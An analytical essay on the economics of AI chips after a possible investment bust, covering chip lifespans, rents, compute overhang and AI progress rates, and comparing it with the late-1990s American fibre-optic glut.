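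Chips are usually retired because better ones become available. Cao and colleagues measured how fast four generations of chips could serve a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. The last two columns below are calculated from their measurements and the US electricity price they used.

| Chip | Price per chip, March 2026 | Chips needed to match one B200 | Electricity to match one B200 for an hour |
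|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $75,000 (new) | 1 | $0.08 |
| H100 | $18,500 (used) | 1.9 | $0.10 |
| A100 | $5,800 (used) | 4.3 | $0.20 |
| V100 | $60 (used) | about 390 | $3.30 |

The B200 ran on newer software than the H100 and A100, which makes it look somewhat better by comparison. The electricity figures are about half of what the Bank of Italy economists' estimate would imply, so the ratios are more reliable than the amounts.

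An old chip stops being worth its electricity when renting a newer chip costs less than powering enough old chips to do the same work. For V100s running this model, that happens once a B200 rents for less than about $3.30 an hour. For A100s, the threshold is only about $0.20. Four A100s also need more space, networking and maintenance than one B200, and at the rack's rate of about $0.13 per chip-hour, these costs raise the A100 threshold to roughly $0.80. B200 rents would have to fall by more than 90 percent before switching off A100s made sense.

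V100s do so badly here partly because each has only 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model of this size. Cao and colleagues ran it on no fewer than 16 of them. With a model of 8 billion parameters, which fits on one chip, about 36 V100s match a B200. Cheap models that anyone can download therefore help keep old chips in use. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that such models complete a task for about a fifth of the cost of comparable closed ones, though Ornn sells chip-price data and has an interest in the subject.

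Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that an owner who cannot get more electricity will compare chips by what they earn per kilowatt. By Cao and colleagues' figures, a megawatt of A100s produces about 40 percent as much as a megawatt of B200s, so an owner with cash replaces A100s that still earn more than they cost to run. Goedecke points out that an owner without cash keeps running them. Chips may therefore stay in service longer in a bust than in a boom. Amazon's early retirements fit that pattern, since they came while it was spending heavily on AI.

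A chip's time at the frontier is shorter than its working life. Epoch AI looked at models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For the V100 and later designs, the median time from a chip's release to the last such model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5, though only five designs were old enough to count. If the pattern holds, a chip released at the start of 2025 would drop out of the largest training runs around the end of 2028, although it could serve users well into the 2030s. If such chips reached the market as surplus in 2027, they would have less than two years left at the frontier.

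### What remains after the chips

About a third of the money in the Bank of Italy example goes into things that outlast the chips. The analysis of Jean Zay spreads the cost of the cooling system over 20 years and the cost of the power equipment over 25. Friedman, in *What if We're Building too Much AI Infrastructure?*, says substations and transmission lines last more than 30 years, but cites no source.

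Friedman worries that halls designed around today's hot, power-hungry chips will be useless if the technology changes. A reader replied that one of Chicago's largest data centres was built around 1920 as a printing plant, and that its strong floors and ample power suited its new use. Both points can hold, because land and a grid connection keep their value under almost any technology, while cooling pipes laid out for one kind of rack may not.

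Inheriting a site reduces the cost of later compute only modestly. In the Bank of Italy example, the site adds about $0.15 to each rented GPU-hour, before interest, if its cost is spread over 20 years instead of five. A company that got the site for free would still have to spend $1.19 per rented hour on new chips. It would benefit more from the time saved, because the site already has power and a new one may wait years for it.

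### Why scattered chips are worth less for training

A large training run proceeds in steps. In each step, each group of chips works through its own batch of data and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then combine their results, and none can properly begin the next step until the combined result arrives, so a single slow chip or link delays every group.

Distance makes this worse. Suppose two sites each hold a copy of a one-trillion-parameter model, and after every step each sends the other its proposed changes, at two bytes per parameter. The transfer takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one trillion bits a second. If the calculation takes 10 seconds, the chips spend more than half their time waiting. Engineers can send data during the calculation, compress it or exchange it less often, but these methods take work and some make the training less effective.

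Technical problems help explain why SpaceX rents Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. According to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX ran into delays when it tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. An ageing network and a mix of chip generations made the work harder.

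Large clusters also break down often. *MCCL* (2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 chips in which each network link fails on average once in five years. Five years is 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links the first failure comes after about 26 minutes. One failed GPU can interrupt the whole job because the chips work in lockstep (*From Detection to Recovery*, 2026). *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error records to project that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover such failures. The spares have to be on the same network, so chips in another city cannot be used.

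Serving users is much less demanding than training. A server that holds a complete copy of a model can answer questions without a fast connection to other servers. Even a model too large for one server can run over slow links. Cao and colleagues spread a model's layers across a chain of up to 80 V100s, with each chip running one or more layers and passing its results to the next. This needed only about 3 gigabytes a second between chips, while a B200's built-in links carry 1,800.

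Rents already reflect some of these differences. EconoTimes reported that on 28 November the H100 rented for $2.95 per GPU-hour, less than a third of the B200's rent. B200 customers pay about 40 percent more for the same peak amount of arithmetic, presumably because the chip has more memory, faster links and a newer design. Musk's remark about the rising price of tightly connected clusters also suggests that customers pay extra for fast links.

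The way a failed owner's chips are sold affects what buyers can do with them. A buyer who takes over a whole site, with its switches, cables and power supply, can start a large training run there. If the lenders sell the racks in small lots to many buyers, those buyers can still use the chips to run trained models and experiments, but someone would have to gather the chips and rebuild the network before training a frontier model on them.

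## Whether cheaper compute speeds up AI progress

A glut of chips can speed up a single lab's progress more than the whole industry's. If rental prices collapse, a lab that keeps its budget can rent several times as much compute, but the industry as a whole can only use the chips that exist.

### What one lab gains

If the rent for a GPU-hour falls by a factor f and a lab spends as much as before, it gets f times the compute. If training compute normally grows by a factor g each year, the fall is worth

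t = ln f / ln g

years of growth. Epoch AI puts the growth in frontier training compute at four to five times a year. With g = 5, a fivefold fall in rent is worth one year of growth. For the B200, a fall from the late-November rent of $9.52 to the full cost of $2.16 would be worth 11 months. A fall all the way to the running cost of $0.38 would be worth two years.

Most labs would get only part of the benefit because they have signed long contracts. If 70 percent of a lab's spending is committed to contracts at the old rent, a fivefold fall in rent lets it buy five times as much compute with only the other 30 percent. Its total compute rises from 100 units to 220 (70 + 150), a gain of about six months.

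The gain also comes only once, because an unusually big jump in training compute brings future capabilities forward, but a lab cannot keep making jumps of that size. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd makes this point about Anthropic's Mythos model, which costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor and may be about five times as large.

Labs have increased their compute mainly by spending more. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. At Anthropic's pace, a fivefold fall in the price of renting compute would add as much compute as 14 months of spending growth. If a bust stopped the lab from raising its budget for longer than that,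 it would have less compute than on its earlier path.

### What the industry gains

Lower rents can bring idle chips into use but don't add new ones. If customers use 70 percent of the installed chips, lower rents can raise use to 100 percent at most, a gain of 43 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, the stock grows by 43 percent in about four months.

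If rents fall to a fifth of their old level, a lab that keeps its whole budget can rent five times as much compute, but if use across the industry rises only 1.43-fold, other customers must be spending less. Total spending on rented compute is the rent multiplied by the number of GPU-hours, so in this case it drops to 29 percent of its old level. Rents can therefore fall this far only if customers as a group spend far less (or, where they have long contracts, will spend far less once those run out).

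Research compute can grow faster than total use. Say half of the 70 chips in use do research and half serve users. If all 30 idle chips go to research, research compute rises from 35 to 65, or by 86 percent. Moving half of the serving chips to research as well would bring it to about 82, or 2.4 times the starting level. Labs can move serving chips without any glut, but it costs them revenue. Labs also differ in how much compute they have left to move. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical lab that already gives 66 percent of its compute to capability research, and so could increase that research compute by only about half even if it gave up everything else.

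The frontier labs have more room to grow by taking a larger share of compute from other users. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. If they started from 20 percent and grew a third faster than the world total, they would double their share in about two and a half years and hold some 80 percent within five. A glut could speed this up if the two labs had cash when others did not. Once they had taken over the other users' chips, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Even without a bust, keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

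### The stock of chips after a bust

After the first shock, the supply of compute depends on how many chips owners buy and how many they retire. If K is the stock of compute, d the share that owners lose or retire each year, and I the year's purchases, then

K next year = (1 − d) × K + I.

Suppose the stock is 100 units and d is 15 percent. To double the stock in a year, owners would have to buy 115 units. In a bust they might buy only 25. The table compares three years of that bust with two alternatives. In the first, the boom continues and the stock doubles every year. In the second, companies never speculated and built only the 70 units that customers wanted at full cost, then expanded by 30 percent a year along with demand.

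| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom continues | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Overbuild, then bust | 100 | 110 | 119 | 126 |
| Build-out matches demand | 70 | 91 | 118 | 154 |

The bust immediately slows the growth of compute, and after three years the world has less than a sixth of the compute it would have had if the boom had continued. For about two years, the overbuild provides more compute than a build-out that matched demand would have, and after that it provides less.

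In December 2026, the right baseline for judging whether a crash would slow AI down is a continued boom, or whatever growth lenders and power companies would have allowed. If the question is whether speculation has brought powerful AI closer, the baseline is the matched build-out. An overbuild can therefore speed AI up compared with the matched build-out, even though the bust that follows slows it down compared with the boom.

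These numbers depend on the assumptions. If demand grows by 20 percent a year instead of 30, the matched build-out reaches only 121 after three years, and the overbuild stays ahead throughout. Epoch AI says chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, steady spending would buy 25 units, then 32.5, then 42, and the stock after the bust would reach 149 instead of 126.

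Purchases may not stay low for three years either. Demand can keep growing through a bust, as internet traffic did after 2001. In the example, demand catches up with the stock of chips after two years, and rents should then recover enough to make new chips worth buying. A bust leaves the world with less compute than a matched build-out only if lenders stay frightened, or chip-making capacity stays reduced, for longer than the surplus lasts.

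### If progress follows compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by the "time horizon", a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the time a human would need for software tasks that the agent completes with 50 percent reliability. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

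In the model, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The first equation treats better algorithms as a substitute for compute. If A doubles, a training run does as well as one with twice the chips. In the second, experiments produce the better algorithms, with λ setting how much extra experimental compute helps and β setting how much harder new ideas become to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If F is also a power law, and if training and experiments grow in step, then

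growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute,

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 percent more training compute. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The three researchers estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, a figure for OpenAI from earlier work.

To check that γ stays constant, they looked at Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose developers trained several sizes with much the same methods. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after adjusting for how well each size balanced parameters against training data. The fit spans about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it rests on only two families, and the gains level off somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

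One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which the company's compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Agents would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone would come seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the wait falls in the slow period. Delays also grow if extra compute brings diminishing returns, in which case a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two. Adding research staff as a second input changes little. Halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

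Suppose that in the bust shown in the table, Anthropic and OpenAI raise their joint share from 20 percent of the original stock to 40 percent of the stock three years later. Their compute would grow from 20 to 50, a factor of 2.5, whereas at fourfold growth a year it would have grown 64-fold. If fourfold growth produced the old trend, the model implies that the time horizon would double every 32 months instead of every seven. In practice the slowdown would be more gradual, because in the second equation algorithms keep improving for a while after experimental compute stops growing.

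By the same estimates, a one-off fall in rent that let developers use five times the training compute would roughly double the time horizon (5^0.45 ≈ 2), equal to seven months of progress on the old trend. The gain would grow as the extra experiments produced better algorithms.

All of this assumes that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a self-accelerating process in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, without needing more chips. Their forecast holds only until such a process begins.

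### How much of progress comes from algorithms

Evidence from late 2026 suggests a larger role for algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more.

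A training run of that size is cheap for a frontier lab. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second (an illustrative figure), 10^26 operations take about 69 million GPU-hours. At the late-November rent of $2.95 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $205 million, or 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. An 80 percent fall in rent would save about $160 million, which would matter little to Anthropic but a lot to a startup that wanted to train a model on the same scale.

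The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster in 2026. This loss, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, leaving out one that is still internal. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. One METR employee, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it.

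Loss is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. GPT-4o and o3, two earlier OpenAI models, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In 2026, a sevenfold acceleration in the improvement of OpenAI's loss did not bring a matching acceleration in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices stayed on trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

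Anthropic's models have also improved faster, but researchers disagree about how much of this is due to compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that they are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI now helps with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts METR's estimate of AI's share of the speedup at 80 percent and argues that the true share is below half. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute accounts for part of the speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has run since 2024, suggests that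 the cause may be large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up by a similar factor when OpenAI introduced this in 2024, and Anthropic may have got the same gain a year later.

The faster algorithms improve, the less a fall in rent is worth in time. If they make compute a times as effective each year, progress comes from both sources and the earlier formula becomes

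t = ln f / (ln g + ln a).

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a is about 3.5. A fivefold fall in rent, which equals a year of compute growth, would then equal nearly seven months of total progress. In a newsletter on software progress, Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. At 10, the same fall equals five months of total progress. These estimates are rough. Much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may come from better training data, and published estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.1 to 300.

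### How much compute new algorithms need

Better algorithms may drive most AI progress and still depend on chips, if researchers need large experiments to find them. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) separate improvements that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. They retrained small versions of GPT-2 with and without several well-known improvements. Three that help at any scale, including layer normalisation and FlashAttention, together gave the same gain as using 3.5 times as much compute. Improvements that depend on scale made the small models worse.

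The improvements that depend on scale have been much larger. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, brought a gain equivalent to using 20 to 50 times as much compute. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributes perhaps 99 percent of all past gains to scale-dependent improvements. That figure depends heavily on the transformer, since it and its derivatives make up nearly all the large cases.

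Epoch AI describes a study that found the same pattern. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The advantage would be more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations if the trend held, but no experiment in the study went beyond 10^18, so that figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

If large gains appear only at large scale, a bust that stops training runs from growing would slow algorithmic progress too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect is small and illustrates it with invented numbers. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. With the 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, so the new algorithms appear to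 be 3.3 times as efficient. If the lab had kept its training compute at the 2025 level, they might have been 2.5 times as efficient, which is still most of the year's gain. Only the labs know whether real figures look like this, and Davidson asks them to publish theirs.

Researchers also need compute to test ideas before using them in a big run. In a comment that Josephson reports, Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few runs reach frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100s. A glut would help most with experiments of this size, which don't need a giant cluster. Renting a hundred H100s at $2.95 an hour each costs about $50,000 a week. At a fifth of that price it would cost about $10,000, which many university groups could afford.

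Cheap experiments help only as far as someone has ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Doubling research compute raises the speed of progress by 37 percent, close to the 41 percent in Gan's model. If the lab also laid off 43 percent of its researchers, progress would return to its original speed. However, labour includes the work of AI agents, which run on the same chips. If agents did nearly all the research, halving chip rents would let a lab double both inputs with the same budget, and progress could be up to twice as fast. A glut would therefore speed up research more in 2027 than in 2023, when people wrote nearly all the code.

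### The dispute over overhang

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman gave avoiding a compute overhang as one reason to build powerful AI early. If it arrives soon, less unused compute will have piled up, so capabilities should rise more gradually and people will have more time to adapt. The argument holds only if compute stays scarce relative to what developers know how to do with it. A speculative overbuild weakens the argument by adding the unused compute that early development was supposed to avoid.

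It is unclear how suddenly developers could use those chips. In a footnote to his post for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman describes two extremes. In the first, labs can turn money into compute efficiently and capabilities depend on compute alone, so a lab with ten times the compute immediately reaches the matching level of capability. In the second, a training run much larger than any before it brings almost no benefit. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

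McCandlish's disclosure is evidence against the first extreme. Anthropic could have done much larger final runs than most of those it did in 2026, so it evidently expected more from other uses of its compute. One likely reason is that a larger model costs more to run each time a customer uses it. A glut would lower that cost too, making it worthwhile to train some larger models that are too expensive to serve today.

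A bust would also weaken the forces that normally help a lab catch up. Stein-Perlman lists several ways AI progress leads to more progress, including revenue, investment, the ability to attract researchers, and user data. Investment would fall in a bust almost by definition. AI Impacts argues that bans can similarly drive away venture capital and talent by ending the excitement around a technology. The money may return quickly once a ban ends, but researchers who have moved to other fields take longer to replace.

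Jeffrey Heninger searched for precedents on behalf of AI Impacts and found only one, the land speed record. He also found pauses with internal causes, which he excluded because no outside event had caused them. The clearest case is optical cables, whose performance stalled because the next generation needed three technical changes at once. After engineers had made all three, performance climbed quickly back to its old trend.

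OpenAI's recent history may be similar. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its research and its stock of chips kept growing. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problems in March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used up its compute overhang in a few larger runs over the next five or six months. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, a lab whose research is ready can use spare compute within months, although capability indices suggest that the abilities of OpenAI's models improved much less than their loss did.

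Speed matters because an overhang is dangerous only if using it lets developers progress faster than they otherwise would. If a bust leaves behind enough chips for two years of normal growth, but labs need two years to hire staff, rebuild networks and run the intermediate experiments, progress is no faster than usual. OpenAI already had its researchers, money and data centres in place. After a bust, the other inputs would be scarce despite the plentiful chips, so most developers would probably take longer than OpenAI did.

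A crash would not necessarily leave AI labs short of compute, because most of the loss may fall on the chips' owners. A lab can cut research spending within months, while a data centre needs years of rent to pay for itself. Suppose a lab spends $4 billion a year on compute to serve customers, $4 billion on research compute, and $2 billion on staff and everything else. Customers pay it $7 billion and investors provide the other $3 billion. If investors stop funding the lab and rents stay the same, only $1 billion remains for research compute. If rents halve instead, serving customers costs $2 billion, which leaves $3 billion for research compute. That buys as much as $6 billion did before, so the lab has 50 percent more research compute than it had with investors' funding.

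If a quarter of the lab's customers also leave, its revenue falls to $5.25 billion and serving them costs $1.5 billion. After staff costs, $1.75 billion remains. That buys as much research as $3.5 billion did before the rent fell, which is slightly less than the lab bought at the start. A lab bound by long contracts at the old rent gets none of these savings.

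## What earlier gluts of fibre and chips did

Earlier gluts can help test whether surplus infrastructure creates an overhang. If it does, use should grow faster than before soon after prices collapse. Growth at the old rate would not be evidence of an overhang, because traffic that was already doubling every year would probably have kept doubling without a glut. Slower growth would be evidence against a sudden jump, but low prices could still have helped, since growth might have slowed even more without them.

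The American fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s is the best case for such a test. Prices on some routes fell by about 90 percent in two years, and Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, estimated Internet traffic before and after the crash.

### How the fibre glut came about

A fibre-optic cable holds strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. Owners must "light" a strand by installing lasers and other electronics at its ends before they can use it, and unlit strands are called dark fibre. In the late 1990s, new equipment could send dozens of colours of light through one strand, each carrying a separate channel of data.

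The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to more competition. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. By early 2002, companies had spent about $90 billion in five years and laid nearly 40 million miles of fibre in the United States, according to the Deseret News. In July 2002, Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate Commerce Committee that the telecommunications industry owed nearly $1 trillion by some estimates, a figure that covers much more than fibre. The industry had lost about $2 trillion of market value in two years.

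Many builders expected traffic to double every 90 to 100 days. Doubling every 90 days means roughly 16-fold growth in a year, but actual traffic was only about doubling each year. An industry report described in Laser Focus World traced the claim to a 1997 press release from the telephone company WorldCom and a 1998 US Department of Commerce report. The claim may have been true briefly in 1995 and 1996, as the web spread. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a post to a network engineers' mailing list, adds that executives at UUNet, WorldCom's Internet subsidiary, had mostly been talking about their own network's capacity. Others repeated the claim as if it described everyone's traffic.

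The builders also applied the Internet's supposed growth rate to the whole long-distance network, most of which carried telephone calls and private business data. Odlyzko's 2002 talk *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* gives the shares and growth rates at the end of 1997. The last column below projects them four years ahead.

| Type of traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
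|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private business data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

The result matches Odlyzko's estimate that demand grew about fourfold from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. Over those years, companies increased the miles of fibre fivefold, and new equipment raised what each strand could carry about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, or 125 times as much as demand did.

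Even a company with a good forecast could fail. Odlyzko (2023) recalls in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* that Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, assumed that traffic would double each year and that rivals would struggle to get cable-laying ships, permits and special undersea fibre. The rivals got all three, and many built for a growth rate that Global Crossing had rightly rejected.

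### How much of the fibre was in use

Estimates of the share of fibre in use range from about 1 to 15 percent, partly because they measure different things. In June 2001 the Deseret News reported that only 5 percent of the fibre in the ground was active. Merrill Lynch put the worldwide share below 9 percent that year, and people still repeat a figure of 2.7 percent for 2002.

The research firm TeleGeography estimated that about 10 percent of fibre strands carried traffic and that owners had lit only 10 percent of the available channels on those strands. Usage was therefore about 10 percent when counted by strands, or 1 percent when counted by channels. An analyst at another firm, RHK, put traffic at 5 to 15 percent of the capacity of Internet backbones that already had their electronics installed.

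Such low figures exaggerate the waste. Digging a trench and buying the right to dig it cost far more than the glass, so companies put in spare strands on purpose. The economist Hal Varian noted in his 2002 talk *Telecom Crisis* that installing 266 strands cost no more than installing 24. A company that lit 24 of 266 would be using 9 percent of its fibre without having wasted much money. Networks also keep spare capacity for busy hours and broken cables.

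Some analysts denied that there was a glut. The consulting firm TeleChoice looked at the equipped capacity on 22 major American routes in 2001 and found 14 of them at or above the best operating load and only four close to a glut. Prices still kept falling, probably because any of a dozen or more competitors on a busy route could light another channel for far less than it had cost to build the route.

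### Prices, bankruptcies and buyers

A fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to TeleGeography figures cited in Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*. *Bandwidth price collapse* (Beckert, 2002) reports that prices on most routes fell by more than 90 percent in two to three years, to levels at or below the sellers' costs.

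Internet traffic roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2002. If a company's traffic had also quadrupled but its prices had fallen as much as those on the Los Angeles to New York route, its revenue would have dropped by 57 percent. Companies with large debts could not survive that for long. Global Crossing, 360networks, Williams Communications, KPNQwest, Genuity and WorldCom all filed for bankruptcy. Powell counted 23 bankruptcies among American wireline and fixed wireless companies between November 2001 and July 2002. He said customers had suffered only minor disruptions, so the networks mostly kept running through the bankruptcies.

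The buyers paid a small fraction of what the networks had cost. ST Telemedia, a company owned by Singapore's government, invested $250 million for 61.5 percent of Global Crossing, which implies that all the shares were worth about $407 million. Global Crossing said its network had cost more than $15 billion, according to InternetNews' *FCC Approves Global Crossing Deal*. Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* used the company's filings to estimate the cost at nearly $4 billion. The shares were worth between 3 and 10 percent of the construction cost, leaving aside any debts the new company kept.

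In 2003 Level 3, a surviving network company, paid $137 million in cash for Genuity, which had defaulted on a $2 billion credit line. The price announced three months earlier was $242 million, and *Level 3 Closes Genuity Buy, Inks Verizon Contract* (Haley, 2003) attributes the difference partly to the timing of the final paperwork. Some cheap sales involved no bankruptcy. The telephone company Cincinnati Bell, for example, sold its Broadwing network for about $91 million, according to Converge Digest. Level 3 later agreed to pay $1.4 billion for Broadwing, as InternetNews' *Level 3 Plans $1.4B Broadwing Buy* reports, although Broadwing had gained customers and revenue by then.

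WNYC Studios' *A Superhighway of One's Own* reports that Google also quietly bought dark fibre around the country for "pennies on the dollar". Commentators guessed that Google wanted to become an Internet provider, but the company said in 2006 that it needed the fibre to connect its data centres, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google* (2006). Google had money from advertising when the fibre's builders had none, and its use for the fibre did not depend on signing up new households.

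Companies that bought networks cheaply put pressure on owners that had stayed solvent. Beckert expected some networks to return from bankruptcy at a tenth of their construction cost, able to undercut rivals still in debt. One chief executive told him that companies would almost have to go bankrupt to compete. Varian called this "competitive bankruptcy" and warned that it had been widespread among American railways in the 1890s.

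### Traffic slowed after the crash

Odlyzko estimated traffic on American Internet backbones for the years before and after the crash. The figures up to 2002 come from his talk, and the later ones come from his Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies, as reproduced in Wikipedia's *Internet traffic*. The growth rates below use the midpoint of each range.

| Period | Traffic at the start (terabytes a month) | Traffic at the end (terabytes a month) | Average yearly growth |
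|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2000 | 2,500–4,000 | 20,000–35,000 | 104% |
| 2000 to 2002 | 20,000–35,000 | 80,000–140,000 | 100% |
| 2002 to 2006 | 80,000–140,000 | 450,000–800,000 | 54% |
| 2006 to 2011 | 450,000–800,000 | 3,400,000–4,100,000 | 43% |

Traffic growth did not speed up while prices were collapsing, and afterwards the growth rate fell by about half. The estimates are uncertain, but even the lowest figure for 2002 and the highest for 2006 imply growth of 78 percent a year, which is slower than before the crash. If traffic had kept doubling every year after 2002, it would have been about 15 times larger by 2011 than it was.

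Odlyzko and a colleague had predicted that Internet traffic would keep doubling for a decade or more, because people already stored and broadcast far more data than they sent over the Internet. Growth slowed instead, and Odlyzko (2017) writes in *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic* that events had proved the prediction wrong.

International figures are more mixed. Caslon, citing TeleGeography, says cross-border traffic grew 103 percent in 2004 and 49 percent in 2005. *Bandwidth Growth Surges as Prices Stabilize* (Miller 2006) cites a later TeleGeography report that growth picked up again in the year to mid-2006. But prices were falling more slowly by then, which is the opposite of the timing an overhang would predict. Public estimates may miss traffic on private networks such as Google's.

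The glut may still have made traffic higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth rates tend to fall as a network gets larger, and 54 percent a year is fast by most standards. But any boost from cheap fibre was too small to offset whatever was slowing the growth of Internet traffic.

### Why cheap fibre did not produce a jump

The price collapse affected only a small part of the cost of Internet access. By Odlyzko's 2002 figures, American customers other than households spent about $15 billion a year on Internet connections, while carrying all the country's backbone traffic would have cost about $2 billion. Free long-distance capacity would therefore have saved them at most about 13 percent. For a household with broadband, the backbone cost about $3 a month. Most of the rest of the bill paid for the local connection, which was not in surplus.

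Local connections were also scarce. Powell told the senators that about 65 million American households paid for Internet access but only 14 million of them had broadband. He wanted to "uncork" the last mile, the stretch of the network that reaches the home, so that people could use the long-distance capacity. Laser Focus World reports that in the six most competitive American cities, the links within each city had half the total bandwidth of the long-distance links passing through it.

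Households also had little reason to pay for more speed. Varian said demand for broadband at 2002 prices stopped at about 15 percent of households, and that video on demand and widespread teleconferencing had never materialised. File sharing was popular, but much of it infringed copyright. Builders had expected people to change their habits quickly, in "Internet time", but Odlyzko thought new technologies still took about a decade to spread widely.

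Around 2000, as broadband opened up the last mile in South Korea, traffic there briefly doubled about every 100 days, the rate that American builders had expected at home. But fast connections alone were not enough to keep growth high, because people also need something to do with the bandwidth. Hong Kong's connections were much faster than America's, yet its traffic growth had slowed to almost 20 percent a year by the end of 2007, according to Odlyzko's *Threats to the Internet*. Japan also had excellent home connections and slow growth.

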